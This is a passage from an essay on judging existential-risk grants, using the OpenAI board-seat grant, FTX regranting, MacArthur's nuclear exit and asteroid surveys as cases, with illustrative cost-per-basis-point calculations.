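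That last prediction has held up well, as OpenAI became one of the most important AI companies in the world. But the accurate forecast doesn't show that the grant was a good idea, because OpenAI's importance increases both the value of a board seat and the harm done by anything that helped the company move faster.

The influence did not last. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took a large investment from Microsoft. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year. In November 2023, she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and she and two others left the board. An article reposted by Portside described this as a victory for "Team Capitalism" over people who feared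 the technology. The non-profit still has some control. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025), two state attorneys general blocked a plan to sideline its board, and the company had to accept 20 conditions.

Critics had objected from the start. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that OpenAI would draw attention and money away from research on controlling superintelligent AI. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he questioned the price. One suggested explanation was that no other AI organisation could absorb $30 million. Hoffman replied that accepting this would mean disbelieving the foundation's statement that the partnership was the point.

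Later critics put more weight on the speed of AI development. In the 2023 discussion *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a commenter complained that the case for the grant left out what might be its most important harm, accelerating dangerous AI. In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler begins his argument against the grant by claiming that OpenAI doesn't put safety far enough ahead of building more capable systems.

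Defenders reply that OpenAI already existed and had other donors. They say that without the grant it would probably have raised money from investors and created its for-profit arm sooner, so the grant may even have slowed it down. In his podcast interview, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, all else equal, but thought OpenAI had also done good things and set useful precedents. Some people who think the grant was worthwhile have reportedly said that confidentiality agreements stop them from describing what the board seat achieved.

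A calculation with invented numbers shows why the two sides can't settle this with the evidence they have. Suppose the seat had a 10% chance of cutting existential risk by one basis point, which is ten microdooms in expectation. Suppose also that losing a year of preparation for advanced AI would raise the risk by one percentage point, or about 27 microdooms for each day lost. The grant would then do more harm than good if it brought advanced AI forward by more than nine hours. If it delayed advanced AI by a day instead, the delay would reduce the risk by more than the seat would. Nobody can estimate the effect of one early donation on the pace of AI to within a month, let alone nine hours.

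Open Philanthropy sensibly planned to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, and people who attended the board's meetings could probably answer that. But to tell whether the grant raised or lowered existential risk, they would also need to know how it affected the speed of AI development.

The write-up also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was then engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties may have given him unusually good information about OpenAI, but they make it harder for outsiders to treat his judgment as independent.

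### The Future Fund's regrantors

The Future Fund opened in early 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed that November, when the exchange collapsed. It made its own grants and also let selected people, called regrantors, choose projects. They were meant to find good applicants whom a central committee didn't know.

The evidence about how these grants turned out is mostly anecdotal. Young (2026) asked *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* because he suspected that funders were entering a similar period of loose grant-making. He had heard that groups of friends performed for regrantors, and that one regrantor had funded people they found attractive. The fund had kept the regrantors' names private, partly to prevent this kind of behaviour.

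Austin Chen, who works on a similar Manifund programme that names its regrantors, replied that he doubted secrecy had worked well. He thought the worst mistakes were failures to act rather than harmful grants. If he is right, a list of bad grants would miss most of the damage, because nobody records the good projects that regrantors never funded. The stories are good reasons for a funder to require regrantors to disclose conflicts of interest, but they don't show whether regranting found better projects than a committee would have.

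### Leaving a field after an evaluation

The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear security work, tried to judge a whole programme. In the mid-2010s, it made nuclear risk one of its "big bets", aiming to persuade governments to stop producing the materials used in nuclear weapons and to reduce their stocks. The consultancy ORS Impact evaluated the programme. It found that grantees had done useful work, but it saw no clear path to these goals. In 2021, the foundation announced that it would leave the field after a final set of grants.

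Even if an evaluation like this shows that a programme will probably miss its target, the programme may still have reduced risk. Suppose the existential risk from nuclear war rose from 10 basis points to 12 while the programme was running, but would have risen to 13 without it. The programme would have reduced the risk by one basis point, even though it ended up further from its goals. If it cost $100 million, that would be an excellent result by most of the published funding bars.

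MacArthur's departure also affected how much good other funders could do. If a third of a field's yearly budget disappears and returns are logarithmic, each remaining dollar does about 50% more good than before. That would be a reason for others to give more, unless they had independent grounds to think the work was hopeless. A foundation with other uses for its money could reasonably leave, but its decision doesn't prove that nuclear work is a poor use of other funders' money.

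### Counting asteroids

Asteroid surveys offer much better evidence. In 1998, the US Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and astronomers reached that figure soon after the deadline. They can estimate how many they have missed by checking how often new searches find asteroids they have already catalogued. If a fresh search finds 100 large asteroids and 95 of them are already known, their catalogue is probably about 95% complete.

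In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide hits the Earth in an average century at 1 in 6,000. Astronomers had found about 95% of these asteroids, and none was on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. That leaves the danger from the other 5%:

**1/6,000 × 5% = 1/120,000**

The estimated chance of an impact has therefore fallen by about 1.6 basis points. Nobody could do this calculation for a policy campaign, because there is no catalogue of possible wars or AI failures. It is also easy to see when an asteroid survey misses its target. Congress later asked NASA to find 90% of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and astronomers had found fewer than half by then.

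Even so, the fall in the estimate isn't the amount of risk that the survey removed. To estimate that amount, suppose the survey cost $100 million, that people would have had a 50% chance of deflecting any asteroid on course to hit the Earth, and that one such impact in a hundred would lead to an existential catastrophe. The expected cut in existential risk is then:

**1.6 basis points × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.008 basis points**

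This comes to about $12.5 billion per basis point, excluding the cost of the deflection mission. If one impact in ten would lead to an existential catastrophe, the figure falls to $1.25 billion. Although the first number in the calculation comes from telescope observations, the last is a guess about how civilisation would cope, since it has never faced such a disaster.

### What a good record would still leave out

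Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found very little usable evidence on whether people who forecast near events well can also be trusted about distant ones. He looked at old forecasts that covered at least ten years, and many were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to come into use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they would have to be. Others were precise but gave no probability, or gave readers no way to tell whether the question had been easy.

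The best evidence Muehlhauser found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose study of expert political judgment included forecasts for up to 25 years ahead. When Tetlock published his main results in 2005, hardly any of the forecasts for ten years or more had come due. Accuracy was worse at three to five years than at one or two, though the fall was smaller than Muehlhauser had expected. Funders' estimates of existential risk often cover a century. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, forecasters' accuracy on the early questions did not correlate with their estimates of long-term risk.

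A funder can still use the record of short-term forecasts to correct its estimates for the early steps of a plan. The hypothetical safety test had a 30% chance of working and a 20% chance of adoption if it did. Adjusting both for the overconfidence in Open Philanthropy's forecasts moves them towards 50%, to about 32% and 24%. With the other inputs unchanged, the price falls from $33 million per basis point to about $26 million. But if the test would remove only one basis point of risk when everything goes well, instead of ten, the price is about $260 million. That mistake could go unnoticed even if the team delivered on time and regulators adopted the test, as forecast.
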